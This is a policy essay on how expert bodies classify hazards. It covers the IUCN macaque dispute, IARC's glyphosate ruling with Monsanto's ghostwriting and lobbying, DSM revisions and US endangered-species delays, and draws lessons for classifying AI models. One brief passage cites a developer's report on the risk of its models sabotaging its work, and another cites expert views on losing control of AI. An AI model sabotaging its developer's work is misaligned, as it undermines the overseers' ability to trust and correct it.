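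In June of that year, IUCN (2024) ruled that both sides had made mistakes. The assessors had used a generation length of about 14 years, based partly on captive animals, which may live longer. The petitioners wanted nine years, and the committee settled on ten. It also criticised how the assessors had measured a decline in a protected area of Cambodia. They had apparently compared the first and last counts in an erratic ten-year series, which gave a fall of 50 per cent. A curve fitted to all the counts gave a fall of just under 30 per cent.

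The petition still failed after this correction. A population that keeps about 70 per cent of its animals each decade has about 34 per cent left after three ten-year generations (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That is a loss of about 66 per cent, well over the 50 per cent needed for an Endangered listing.

The petitioners also relied on the researchers who had collected the Cambodian data and called the population "stable". The committee answered that the researchers used "stable" for any trend on which fewer than 95 per cent of their repeated analyses agreed. In this case, 71 per cent of the analyses showed a decline. The committee thought a conservation list should not require 95 per cent agreement, because that would miss too many real declines.

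That is right in principle, but the committee then overstated its case. It wrote that there was "71% certainty" for suspecting a decline of more than 60 per cent over three generations. But 71 per cent was the probability of a decline of any size, so the probability of one that large must be lower.

The committee kept the long-tailed macaque listed as Endangered for the time being, but said it would withdraw the assessment unless the assessors produced a better one within eight months. They had to address evidence against their conclusion, explain how they had consulted experts, and drop words such as "insidious" and "ominous". The petitioners treated this as a success in the National Association for Biomedical Research's *NABR Commends the IUCN's Decision to Reassess the Status of Long-Tailed Macaques*. But the new assessment, published in October 2025, also listed the species as Endangered.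 Aarhus University (2025) reports that the new assessment inferred a decline of 50 to 70 per cent over the past 30 years, whereas the earlier one had only predicted a future decline.

Malene Friis Hansen was the lead author of both the challenged assessment and the new one. An appeal would be more convincing if someone else redid the work, although the committee did review the new assessment. Even so, the petition forced the assessors to organise their evidence and answer objections in writing, whereas Landrigan and colleagues could only write to a journal.

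### Should the count be public?

A reader who knows that "a minority" disagreed about aspartame can't tell whether it was two people or twelve. Suppose 60 per cent of qualified experts would choose Group 2B and the rest 2A, and IARC picked 25 of them at random. About 15 per cent of such panels would have a majority for 2A. If 80 per cent favoured 2B, fewer than one panel in 1,000 would. Real panels are not random samples, and members change their minds as they talk, but a regulator should still treat a classification that passed by 13 to 12 as much less secure than one that passed by 23 to 2.

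Publishing members' names with the vote count could expose them to lobbying and lawsuits, but a body can report that seven of its 25 members dissented, and print their reasons, without naming them. In a small group of specialists, readers might still guess who dissented, so the minority should decide how much detail to give.

Interested parties will also quote the dissent. The campaign group foodwatch (2025) has already used the minority view on aspartame, calling the disagreement important, but it also correctly stated that the result was 2B and the evidence was limited. People who dislike a classification will attack it with or without a minority report, but if they quote one, they are at least repeating an argument the experts really had.

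More seriously, members who expect a vote may stop trying to persuade each other. The remedy is to vote late and in private. In the Delphi method, which the macaque ruling mentions as a way to reduce bias, experts give their judgments separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. This would also deal with Schachtman's complaint about crowd pressure.

In November 2020, ten of 11 outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration said that the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was not good enough evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the following June, and three advisers resigned. Because the vote was public, anyone could see how far the agency had departed from their advice. Bodies like IARC should likewise publish the vote count for each disputed grade, along with the minority's reasons in its own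 words.

### Dissent about AI

The EU's Scientific Panel will need such a rule when it votes on its first alert about an AI model. Article 90 of the AI Act does not require an alert to report the vote count or the objections of dissenting members, but the panel may add other information it considers relevant, so it could include both without a change in the law. A failed vote is harder to handle because it produces no alert. If 30 of the 60 members think a model is dangerous, one short of the majority they need, the public may never hear of their concern. The panel should publish a short notice when a proposed alert fails, unless that would reveal a weakness someone could exploit.

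When experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the disagreement. The January 2025 edition explained that some experts thought a loss of control over AI was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is more informative than a compromise sentence that everyone can accept. But the report did not say how many of its experts held each view, so a reader could not tell a fringe position from a common one.

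AI companies usually reveal less about disagreement among their experts than scientific classification bodies do. OpenAI's system cards generally give the company's conclusion without saying whether anyone in its Safety Advisory Group objected. Anthropic did better in October 2025, when it published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with reviews by an internal team and by METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR accepted the report's overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Developers could publish similar reviews whenever they decide that a model is below a threshold.

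Like the psychiatrists, employees who lose such an argument have often had to choose between silence and resignation. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously and to stop punishing public criticism.

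The law now protects some employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports. EU whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

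These laws are much more useful to someone who has discovered wrongdoing than to an evaluator who thinks colleagues read an ambiguous trial too generously, because a company can misjudge a threshold without breaking any rule. Any evaluator should be able to attach a signed or anonymous objection to a model's file, and the company should have to show the whole file to its outside auditor and, in Europe, to the AI Office.

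## How do companies and governments push back?

Panel members usually stop arguing about a classification when their meeting ends, but outsiders can contest it for years. IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, and the dispute that followed involved scientific journals, the US Congress and, in June 2026, the Supreme Court.

### Two agencies, two answers

Glyphosate was for decades the active ingredient in Roundup, which Monsanto sold to farmers and gardeners worldwide. In March 2015 an IARC working group classified it as "probably carcinogenic" (Group 2A). Some news reports, including Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), wrongly give the classification as "possibly carcinogenic" (Group 2B).

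IARC's working group found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence that it does in animals. It also found strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA and cause oxidative stress, a chemical imbalance that harms cells. Under IARC's 2019 table, limited human evidence plus either the animal finding or the cell-damage finding is enough for Group 2A. A critic who accepts the human finding would have to overturn both of the others to move glyphosate to a lower group.

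The US Environmental Protection Agency has held since 1991 that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer. It reviewed the question again after IARC's decision and kept its view. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026).

*How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) compares the laboratory tests for DNA damage that each agency used. The two sets of tests gave almost opposite results. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished tests that pesticide makers had commissioned, while IARC relied mostly on tests published in journals because it admits only public evidence.

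| Tests for DNA damage | Positive company tests | Positive published tests |
|---|---|---|
| All tests of glyphosate alone | 1 of 52 | 35 of 52 |
| All tests of weedkillers containing it | 0 of 43 | 49 of 65 |
| Bacterial tests only, both kinds of sample | 0 of 51 | 1 of 7 |
| Micronucleus tests in live mammals only, both kinds of sample | 1 of 29 | 9 of 19 |

Part of the gap between company and published results on glyphosate comes from the choice of test. More than half the company tests used bacteria, in which glyphosate almost never causes mutations, although the EPA requires only one such test. But the gap remains when both sides ran the same kind of test. In micronucleus tests, which look for signs of broken chromosomes, 3 per cent of the company results in live mammals were positive, compared with 47 per cent of the published ones. Companies sometimes discounted a positive result because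 the dose was very high, and academics may have left some negative results unpublished, but nobody knows how much each of these contributed.

Benbrook testified for the plaintiff in the first Roundup trial, which is a reason to check the figures. Anyone can check them, because both agencies published lists of the tests they considered.

The EPA also looked mainly at pure glyphosate, whereas the products people spray contain other chemicals too. Some of these help glyphosate get through the surface of a leaf, and can also help it get into human cells. The EPA was mainly concerned with people who eat food with traces of glyphosate on it, while IARC gave weight to studies of five groups of people who lived or worked around heavily sprayed land. Four of those groups showed signs of DNA damage.

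The two conclusions therefore conflict less than they seem to. In 2016 the EPA wrote that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer "at doses relevant for human health risk assessment". Glyphosate could be harmless on bread and still be dangerous to someone who applies it for 20 years with a leaking backpack sprayer. But the two agencies also disagree about the science. The EPA saw no convincing evidence that swallowing glyphosate causes mutations in live animals, while IARC called the overall evidence of DNA damage strong.

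In 2019 the EPA called its review "more robust" than IARC's because IARC considers only published studies. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, quotes the remark on its website. The EPA did see more company data, but by Benbrook's count it overlooked or gave no weight to 67 published tests that IARC used, 55 of them positive.

### Monsanto's answer

Emails made public in a 2017 lawsuit show how Monsanto planned to respond to IARC. In 2015 William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, suggested a new paper. Company staff would write it, and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled a review from 2000 the same way. *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment* (Novotny, 2022), a strongly anti-industry paper, describes the email as part of a plan to cast doubt on IARC's report before it came out.

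Other parts of the response also hid Monsanto's role. According to a briefing IARC gave its governing bodies, Forbes took down a March 2015 article after The New York Times revealed that Monsanto had ghostwritten it. *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* presented the conclusions of four expert panels that disagreed with IARC. Its full title calls the panels "independent", but Monsanto had commissioned the review. In 2018, three glyphosate papers by the review's lead author, Gary Williams, and various colleagues received long corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement.

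Le Monde reported that the company's lawyers also wrote to working group members outside the United States and asked for their files. IARC (2017) said that members were worried about the pressure to answer allegations, and that it had reminded all parties not to intimidate them. The statement also mentions that Reuters had approached 16 members. I don't think this was the same kind of pressure as the lawyers' letters, because a scientist can ignore a reporter much more easily than a law firm.

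Monsanto was entitled to argue that IARC was wrong and to pay scientists to help. But readers judge a paper partly by who wrote it, and ghostwriting hid this from them.

### Where the critics have a point

Christopher Portier, the invited specialist who worked part-time for an environmental group, later became a paid expert for people suing Monsanto. He had chaired the advisory group that recommended glyphosate for review in 2014. IARC answers that this group had 21 members and suggested more than 80 agents, and that IARC's own staff chose the five agents for the March 2015 meeting. Wild (2018), then the agency's director, told three members of Congress that IARC had no official relationship with Portier that would let it influence his later work.

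That reply is correct but incomplete, because an agency can ask people for commitments before inviting them. IARC later did this for working group members by banning paid testimony until the full volume appears.

The complaint about missing data is more serious. By 2015 the study of farmers led by Aaron Blair, a member of the working group, had produced newer results, but the group did not consider them because no journal had published them. The results came out in 2017 and again showed no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, although IARC says they included new data on a higher risk of leukaemia.

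IARC was right to apply its rule against considering unpublished results, since an exception for one convenient set would have invited many others. But the rule meant that one member knew of relevant results that the others could not weigh. The obvious remedy is for a new group to review those results now that they are public.

Reuters compared a draft of IARC's glyphosate volume with the final version and reported that IARC had edited out findings that glyphosate did not cause cancer. IARC replied that the working group, not its staff, had made the changes. Most of the changes concerned a review co-written by a Monsanto scientist, which the group thought gave too little information for anyone to check its results. This is a good reason to discount the review. But IARC keeps drafts secret, so outsiders heard the explanation only after a leak had made the changes look suspicious.

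Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, objects that IARC considers evidence even when it has little to do with actual human exposure. This objection is fair for some rodent experiments but not for the studies of farmers, who were exposed to glyphosate in their ordinary work.

### A retraction after 25 years

The review that Heydens mentioned appeared in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* in 2000 and concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Its three named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto. The review became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* quotes an email from May 2000 in which a Monsanto official thanked seven colleagues for their "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers’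 authors".

The journal retracted the review in late 2025, eight years after the emails became public. The journal's co-editor, Martin van den Berg, said he had received no direct complaint until the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes wrote in July 2025. The retraction notice says that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the paper without being credited as authors. It also criticises the paper for basing its conclusions about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies when other research existed. Bayer points out that the acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists for their support.

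Sixty-six researchers want the journal to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues call it censorship, arguing that nobody has shown a scientific error in the retracted paper and that later reviews by regulators reached similar conclusions. Several of them work for chemical companies or consultancies. Another author, Helmut Greim, is an emeritus professor of toxicology whose own 2015 review of glyphosate is under investigation by its publisher, Taylor & Francis. Van den Berg has refused their request, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

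I think the retraction was justified, because a review consists largely of judgments about which studies to trust, and it matters a great deal who made them. The critics are right that ghostwriting doesn't make a conclusion false, and the retraction does little to settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA cited the paper but says it never relied on it for its conclusions.

The case against the two papers that Taylor & Francis is investigating looks weaker so far. In his email, Heydens proposed adding Greim and either Larry Kier or David Kirkland as authors of a new paper, but he did not say who wrote the two now in question. Greim's paper openly listed a Monsanto employee as an author. Kirkland says he and Kier wrote their 2013 paper themselves.

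### Cutting off the money

In early 2018 Republican lawmakers threatened to end American funding for IARC because of its finding on glyphosate, Biesecker reported for the Associated Press. Lamar Smith, chair of the House Science Committee, accused the agency of cherry-picking evidence. The committee's record of a hearing that February, *In Defense of Scientific Integrity* (2018), lists witnesses from both sides, including an EPA adviser and a scientist from an environmental group. Democrats on the committee responded with a report on the chemical industry's efforts to influence the science, according to Agri-Pulse.

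That summer the House Appropriations Committee moved to withhold the roughly $2 million a year that IARC received from the United States, as the journalist Jordan Williams (2018) reported in *House committee defoliates NIH funding for WHO program*. *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests* (2018) describes the congressional intervention as part of a campaign by companies with money at stake. Threatening an agency's funding after a single unwelcome finding warns the next working group that another such finding might also put that funding at risk, even though legislators may reasonably ask whether the agency spends public money well.

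The larger setback for IARC came in 2026, after the United States left the World Health Organization (WHO). The US National Institutes of Health began cutting ties with IARC without announcing it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)* (2026). This seems to be a consequence of leaving WHO rather than a punishment for the glyphosate decision, and it appears likely to end long-running research collaborations.

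IARC's *Status of Collection of Assessed Contributions and CVCA from Participating States* (2026) shows that the United States owed about €4.5 million on 20 February. Of this, €2.8 million was from before 2026 and €1.7 million was for 2026, which many other countries had not paid yet either. IARC can probably survive the loss because it relies on the United States for only a small share of its dues. According to IARC, member states split the first 70 per cent of the budget equally, and only the rest depends on which of five groups a country belongs to, so the American share of the 2026 dues is only about 6.6 per cent.

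### Who decides what the label says?

IARC's finding also led to lawsuits in the United States. By the summer of 2026 Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme*, and tens of thousands were still pending. One plaintiff, John Durnell, had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning.

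On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Under federal pesticide law, the EPA must approve a product's label before anyone can sell the product, and the maker must then use that label. The law also bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Court treated the Missouri claim as such a requirement because it would have made Monsanto add a warning that the EPA had not approved, so federal law blocks claims of this kind.

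Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. Federal law already forbids labels that lack a necessary warning, so in their view Missouri was requiring nothing new. They saw the EPA's approval as a fallible judgment that the label meets this standard.

The ruling settled who decides what goes on the label, not whether glyphosate causes cancer. The U.S. Supreme Court had agreed to hear only whether federal law overrides the state claim. The EPA's position was also less settled than its long record suggests. In 2022, a federal appeals court had set aside the agency's 2020 decision on glyphosate, and the agency was still working on a new assessment.

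The decision may break one of the links between an IARC finding and a legal duty. California put glyphosate on its Proposition 65 list after IARC classified it, but according to The Regulatory Review, the state can probably no longer require the warning on registered pesticides. The ruling still lets states ban a pesticide altogether, but not require a cancer warning on it.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. The Regulatory Review considers it a narrow reading of one clause and expects lawsuits on other grounds to continue. In *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, Hjelmaas expects companies to use the ruling wherever a federal agency approves products under a similar clause.

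### An official who edited the biology

As a political appointee at the US Interior Department, Julie MacDonald helped oversee the agency that lists endangered species. This gave her more direct power than the politicians who attacked IARC from outside. She was an engineer with no training in biology. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, began investigating after an anonymous complaint and reported in March 2007 that she had edited and reshaped the work of field scientists.

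In one dispute, biologists had put the nesting range of a small bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, at 2.1 miles. The agency's director told investigators that MacDonald had made the biologists use 1.8 miles. She had also sent internal documents to outside groups that opposed some of the protections. The inspector general found no crime but concluded that she had broken federal ethics rules, and she resigned within weeks.

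The agency then reviewed eight decisions and said it would revise seven. In 2006 it had protected about 1,800 square miles of habitat for the Canada lynx, and in 2009 it raised this to about 39,000. Not every review led to more protection. In 2010, for example, the agency again declined to list the white-tailed prairie dog. In a second report, in December 2008, the inspector general examined 20 decisions and found that MacDonald had potentially compromised 13.

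These corrections took years and depended on a complaint from inside the agency. MacDonald could change the science before the public saw it because the same agency assessed species and decided whether to list them. In Canada, an official who wanted to keep the lynx off the list would have had to overrule a published recommendation.

### What protected the findings

Glyphosate is still in Group 2A, so the campaign failed in its most direct aim. IARC had written its rules on evidence before anyone knew which side they would favour in 2015, so it could refuse exceptions without seeming to invent an excuse. The public evidence also helped, because critics and defenders could argue about named studies. The EPA's conclusion is harder to check because much of it depends on tests that companies never published.

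IARC also asks outsiders not to lobby meeting participants or send them material, and says it will publicize attempts to influence a meeting. Monsanto could still send an observer, who saw the drafts and heard the debate. The lawyers' letters came too late to affect the classification, but they may discourage other scientists from joining a working group. An agency that wants volunteers should therefore promise them legal help if a company demands their files.

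Involving several bodies protects against errors as well as pressure. The EPA could reject IARC's conclusion, California could adopt it, and juries could hear experts on both sides. This was messy and expensive, but nobody could settle the dispute by gaining control of one agency. The Supreme Court has now made pesticide warnings depend much more on the EPA alone.

### Lobbying over AI

AI companies have mostly fought over criteria, because no independent panel yet classifies individual models. In a 2022 paper sent to EU officials, which TIME published the following year, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Chemical companies make a similar argument when they ask regulators to judge how people use a substance rather than the substance itself. OpenAI's point was reasonable for a model as weak as GPT-3, but the company's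 own framework now classifies models by their capabilities.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had promising domestic AI companies to protect. The final Act kept binding rules but left much of the detail to a code of practice, and lobbyists then turned to the code.

Early in 2025 a senior Meta executive called the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI unworkable, and the US government also objected to it. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies must assess, but by the third draft assessing it was optional. The independent experts who led the drafting may have changed their minds without being pressured, but campaign groups complained that AI developers had better access to them than anyone else. Meta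 refused to sign the final version, though it still has to obey the EU AI Act.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of any threshold based on computation. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the same figure of 10^26 operations and dropped stronger duties such as independent audits.

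New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a law without that ban and with a maximum first fine of $1 million. A political fund with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, chose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target.

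AI companies sometimes lobby for regulation as well as against it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. A safety-minded developer may also gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

Companies will have more reason to pressure individual experts once the EU's Scientific Panel starts sending alerts about particular models. The AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but a company can still influence them through informal contact, such as a friendly phone call. The panel should ask companies to send all their material through the AI Office and should publish any attempt to bypass it. It should also write down what justifies an alert before it has a particular model in mind. Otherwise the first company to receive an alert will say, perhaps correctly, that the panel made up the standard to fit the case.

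American assessors are more exposed to political pressure. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission more favourable to industry. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If Congress adopted a clause like the one in the pesticide law, a single federal office could decide that a model needs no warning, and no state could require one. Congress should at least let states require warnings until a federal body has examined the model and published its evidence.

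## How often should a classification be revised?

A classification can go out of date because researchers learn more about the item, the item itself changes, or the body rewrites its criteria. Chemicals stay the same, so IARC mostly has to keep up with new studies. A bird population, by contrast, can halve in ten years. In psychiatry, many of the biggest changes have come when the American Psychiatric Association rewrote the definitions.

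The bodies also work to very different schedules.

| System | Ordinary schedule | Faster route |
|---|---|---|
| IARC | A new priority list about every five years, with no fixed date for any one agent | IARC can add an agent if a hazard emerges or a classification needs urgent review |
| DSM | Full editions in 1980, 1994 and 2013, with smaller revisions between them | Proposals for single changes at any time |
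| Red List | Reassessment "at appropriate intervals" | Immediate transfer to a higher category |
| US Endangered Species Act | A review of every listed species at least every five years | Emergency listing for up to 240 days |

### IARC's waiting list

IARC's latest advisory group on priorities, 28 scientists from 22 countries, met in March 2024 to recommend agents for evaluation in 2025 to 2029. The group considered more than 200 candidates, according to *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs* (Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues, 2024). An agent IARC had never reviewed could qualify if people are exposed to it and at least one of the three streams of evidence would support an evaluation. For an agent that already had a classification, the group asked whether new studies might change it.

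Radiofrequency radiation, which mobile phones emit, passed this test because there were new studies of both humans and animals. Glyphosate was also nominated, but it failed because the group thought the existing evidence did not appear to support a change. As a result, no working group has yet weighed the 2017 results on American farmers, which came out too late for the glyphosate meeting. The test saves experts' time, but it relies on a quick guess about what a full review would find.

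By 2024, IARC had not evaluated a pesticide since 2015 or an infectious agent since 2012, and 19 pesticides and ten infectious agents had accumulated on its high-priority list. IARC holds only about three meetings a year, which may be enough to explain both gaps. The fight over glyphosate may have contributed to the pesticide gap, but the gap for infectious agents was longer even though no company was suing over them.

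The list is advisory, and IARC can depart from it. The advisory group suggested leaving cannabis smoking until the second half of the period, but IARC reviewed it in November 2026. The group also said that compelling new evidence of a hazard could justify reviewing an agent sooner. When a working group re-evaluates an agent, IARC requires it to consider all the evidence, not just studies published since the last review, so it can correct an earlier misreading as well as add recent results.

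### A manual without editions

Nineteen years passed between the fourth and fifth full editions of the DSM. Long intervals let doctors, insurers and researchers work from the same definitions, but they also put too much pressure on each deadline. A psychiatrist who failed to get a change into the 2013 edition could expect to wait many years for the next. The American Psychiatric Association also dropped a second stage of testing, partly to publish on time.

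Individual changes no longer have to wait that long. Prolonged grief disorder, a diagnosis for people whose intense grief lasts unusually long, entered the manual in 2022 without a new edition. In January 2026 a committee of the Association proposed "a living document" online, as Michigan Public's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) reports. The Association would invite improvements at regular intervals and judge them by published criteria. The specialists involved could not tell journalists when the next edition would appear, according to Science Media Centre Spain.

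The plan would also change what a diagnosis contains. The American Psychiatric Association describes four parts:

- the patient's circumstances, including income, other illnesses, daily functioning and quality of life
- biological findings, such as blood tests or brain scans
- the diagnosis itself, which could be broad ("psychosis") or specific
- symptoms such as anxiety that occur across many disorders

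The second part would be nearly empty at first, because outside Alzheimer's disease no biological test is yet accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. But useful tests may be coming. About 27 per cent of people with depression have raised levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, and they seem to do better on certain antidepressants than on the most common kind. If researchers confirm a result like this, an online manual could include it within a year or so.

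The psychiatrist Awais Aftab welcomes much of this in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), but calls the lack of a section for psychological factors, such as personality traits, "an inexcusable oversight". He also wants the manual to rate the evidence behind each diagnosis and to explain each threshold. For example, the Association requires 12 months to have passed since the death before prolonged grief can be diagnosed. This is reportedly longer than the research supported, and the Association chose it because it feared a public backlash. Unless the manual records the reason for each threshold, later reviewers can't tell whether new evidence undermines it.

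Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, worries that too much emphasis on biological tests could medicalise ordinary distress. MDLinx's *The DSM is getting a makeover* quotes an anonymous Reddit comment from a therapist with more practical concerns, who fears being held liable if the criteria change between a patient's sessions and expects insurers to use the changes to deny claims. One such comment is weak evidence of what the profession thinks, but the problem is real, because a court or an insurer has to know which criteria applied on the day of the diagnosis. The Association could largely solve this by numbering each version and making changes on one fixed date a year, as the American government does with billing codes.

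### Has the species changed or the ruler?

Revising a classification makes it harder to compare data from different years, even when each version is dated. The DSM added Asperger's disorder in 1994 and merged it into autism spectrum disorder in 2013. Researchers who study autism rates over this period have to work out how much of any change came from these revisions.

In 2001, IUCN raised the Red List's lowest threshold for past declines from 20 to 30 per cent. A species that had lost 25 per cent of its population could count as Vulnerable under the old criterion but not under the new one, even though its population had not changed in between. IUCN has since kept the criteria stable so that real changes in species remain visible.

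Akçakaya and colleagues count 16 updates since 2001 to the guidelines for applying the IUCN Red List criteria. The updates have covered, for example, how to use climate models to predict declines and how to infer from old surveys that a species has died out. The rule about a 50 per cent decline stays the same while the methods for estimating the decline improve. New methods can still move a species into another category, so the criteria are less constant in practice than on paper.

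Whenever a category changes, the assessor must record why. IUCN separates "genuine" changes, where the species' condition has changed, from those caused by better information, revised criteria, past mistakes or a new view of what counts as a species. In one of its examples, assessors listed a species as Endangered because they knew of only 150 mature individuals, below the limit of 250. A new count then found 400, so they moved the species down to Vulnerable.

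The reason depends on where the extra 250 came from. If the known population grew from 150 to 350 and surveyors found another 50 elsewhere, the change is genuine, because the true total was about 200 before. If the known population grew only to 200 and surveyors discovered a stable group of 200, the true total was 350 before. The species should never have been listed as Endangered, and the change counts as new information.

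This record-keeping matters because governments use an index based on genuine changes to track whether biodiversity is improving or declining. Without it, finding previously uncounted frogs of a rare species would look like a conservation success.

### Up at once, down after five years

IUCN moves a species to a higher threat category without delay. It moves a species down only after the species has met none of the higher category's criteria for at least five years. The five years start when the data show that the species no longer qualifies, which may be well before the next assessment. If the original listing was a mistake, IUCN rechecks the species against all the criteria and then corrects the listing immediately.

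The delay prevents a species near a threshold from switching back and forth between categories. If a population sits exactly at the threshold, each annual survey has an even chance of suggesting a recovery. Five surveys in a row would all do so only once in 32 times (0.5^5) if their errors were independent. Errors rarely are independent, since the same surveyors may repeat the same mistake, but five years of data are still much less likely to mislead than one.

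A second reason to ask for more evidence before removing something from a list is that a species may have recovered because of its protection. The Mauritius kestrel, a small falcon, went from eight pairs in the late 1980s to between 56 and 68 in 1994. IUCN's assessors attributed the increase to a ban on hunting, so it doesn't show that the birds would survive if hunting resumed.

The U.S. Endangered Species Act, reproduced in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 4. Determination of Endangered Species and Threatened Species*, requires the government to monitor a recovered species for at least five years after it leaves the list, and to use its emergency powers if the species is at significant risk again. Recovery plans should also set measurable conditions for removing a species from the list, so that landowners and conservationists know in advance what would count as success.

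Caution about removal may leave restrictions in place after they are no longer needed. The Act's five-year reviews should catch such cases, but they don't compel anyone to act, and a scheduled review achieves little if the body can ignore the result. Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Coos County v. Kempthorne* (2008) summarises a ruling about a threatened species that, according to the agency's own review, no longer fitted the population categories the Act protects. The court held that the agency had no enforceable duty to withdraw protection promptly.

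### Twelve years in the queue

Listing a species for protection in the US is supposed to take only about two years. Anyone can petition the government to list a species. The responsible agency then has 90 days, where practicable, to decide whether the petition deserves a full review, and 12 months from the petition to decide whether protection is warranted. If it is, the agency proposes a rule and normally has another year to make it final.

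*Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing* (Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald, 2016) found a median wait for listing of 12.1 years among 1,338 species listed between 1973 and 2014. Plants and invertebrates waited longer than vertebrates. Courthouse News reports that a later study found a median of 9.1 years for 2000 to 2009.

Such medians leave out every species still in the queue. In 2010 campaigners petitioned for the protection of 404 species from the rivers and wetlands of the American southeast. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* (Greenwald et al., 2026) reports that 51 have gained protection and 159 were still waiting 15 years later. Noah Greenwald, who worked on both studies, is employed by the Center for Biological Diversity, a group that petitions and sues over these delays. But the dates are in public records, so the agency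 could easily dispute any errors.

The law lets the agency postpone a decision openly by finding that protection is "warranted but precluded", meaning that the species deserves listing but others come first. The agency must then treat the petition as resubmitted that day, which forces a new finding within a year. The species gets none of the Act's main protections while it waits. The list of waiting species once held more than 250, and the agency agreed to work through it when it settled a group of lawsuits in 2011.

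Only 16 remain, all of them outside the United States, but most of the backlog now consists of other species. Greenwald et al. identified 2,204 American species with enough documented threats to deserve a review. At the historical average of 32 listings a year, the agency would need 69 years to list them all, although some would turn out not to need protection.

Listing under the US Endangered Species Act has recently become far slower. The second Trump administration listed three species in nearly two years, all after court orders, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Protects Fewest Species Ever Under Endangered Species Act* (2026). The agency also missed 39 decisions it had scheduled for the year to September 2026, and it has lost 36 per cent of its staff since 2024. On 30 November it proposed protection for six more species, in response to petitions from between 2007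 and 2012.

The emergency route shows the agency can act faster when the law allows it. If a species faces a significant risk, the agency can list it at once and publish its reasons the same day. The listing ends after 240 days unless the agency has completed the normal procedure. The agency must withdraw the listing sooner if the evidence proves too weak.

### From 8 to 74 per cent in 22 months

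None of these schedules would suit AI. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, which may account for part of the gain, and the exam doesn't measure danger. But the rise took 22 months, much less than the 60 months that an IARC priority list lasts.

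The score rose because companies built new models, while existing ones changed little. Reviewing AI models every year would therefore miss the main source of change. An assessor needs to examine each new model before its release.

Released models can also change, which makes them more like species than chemicals. A developer may retrain a model, give it new tools or remove a safeguard, and users may find ways to get it to do more. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can make such changes. Any of these events should prompt a reassessment of the model, even if its next scheduled review isn't due.

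### Who can move an AI threshold?

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law. It does so through a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers the legislators have granted it. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Including drafting and consultation, a change would probably take most of a year.

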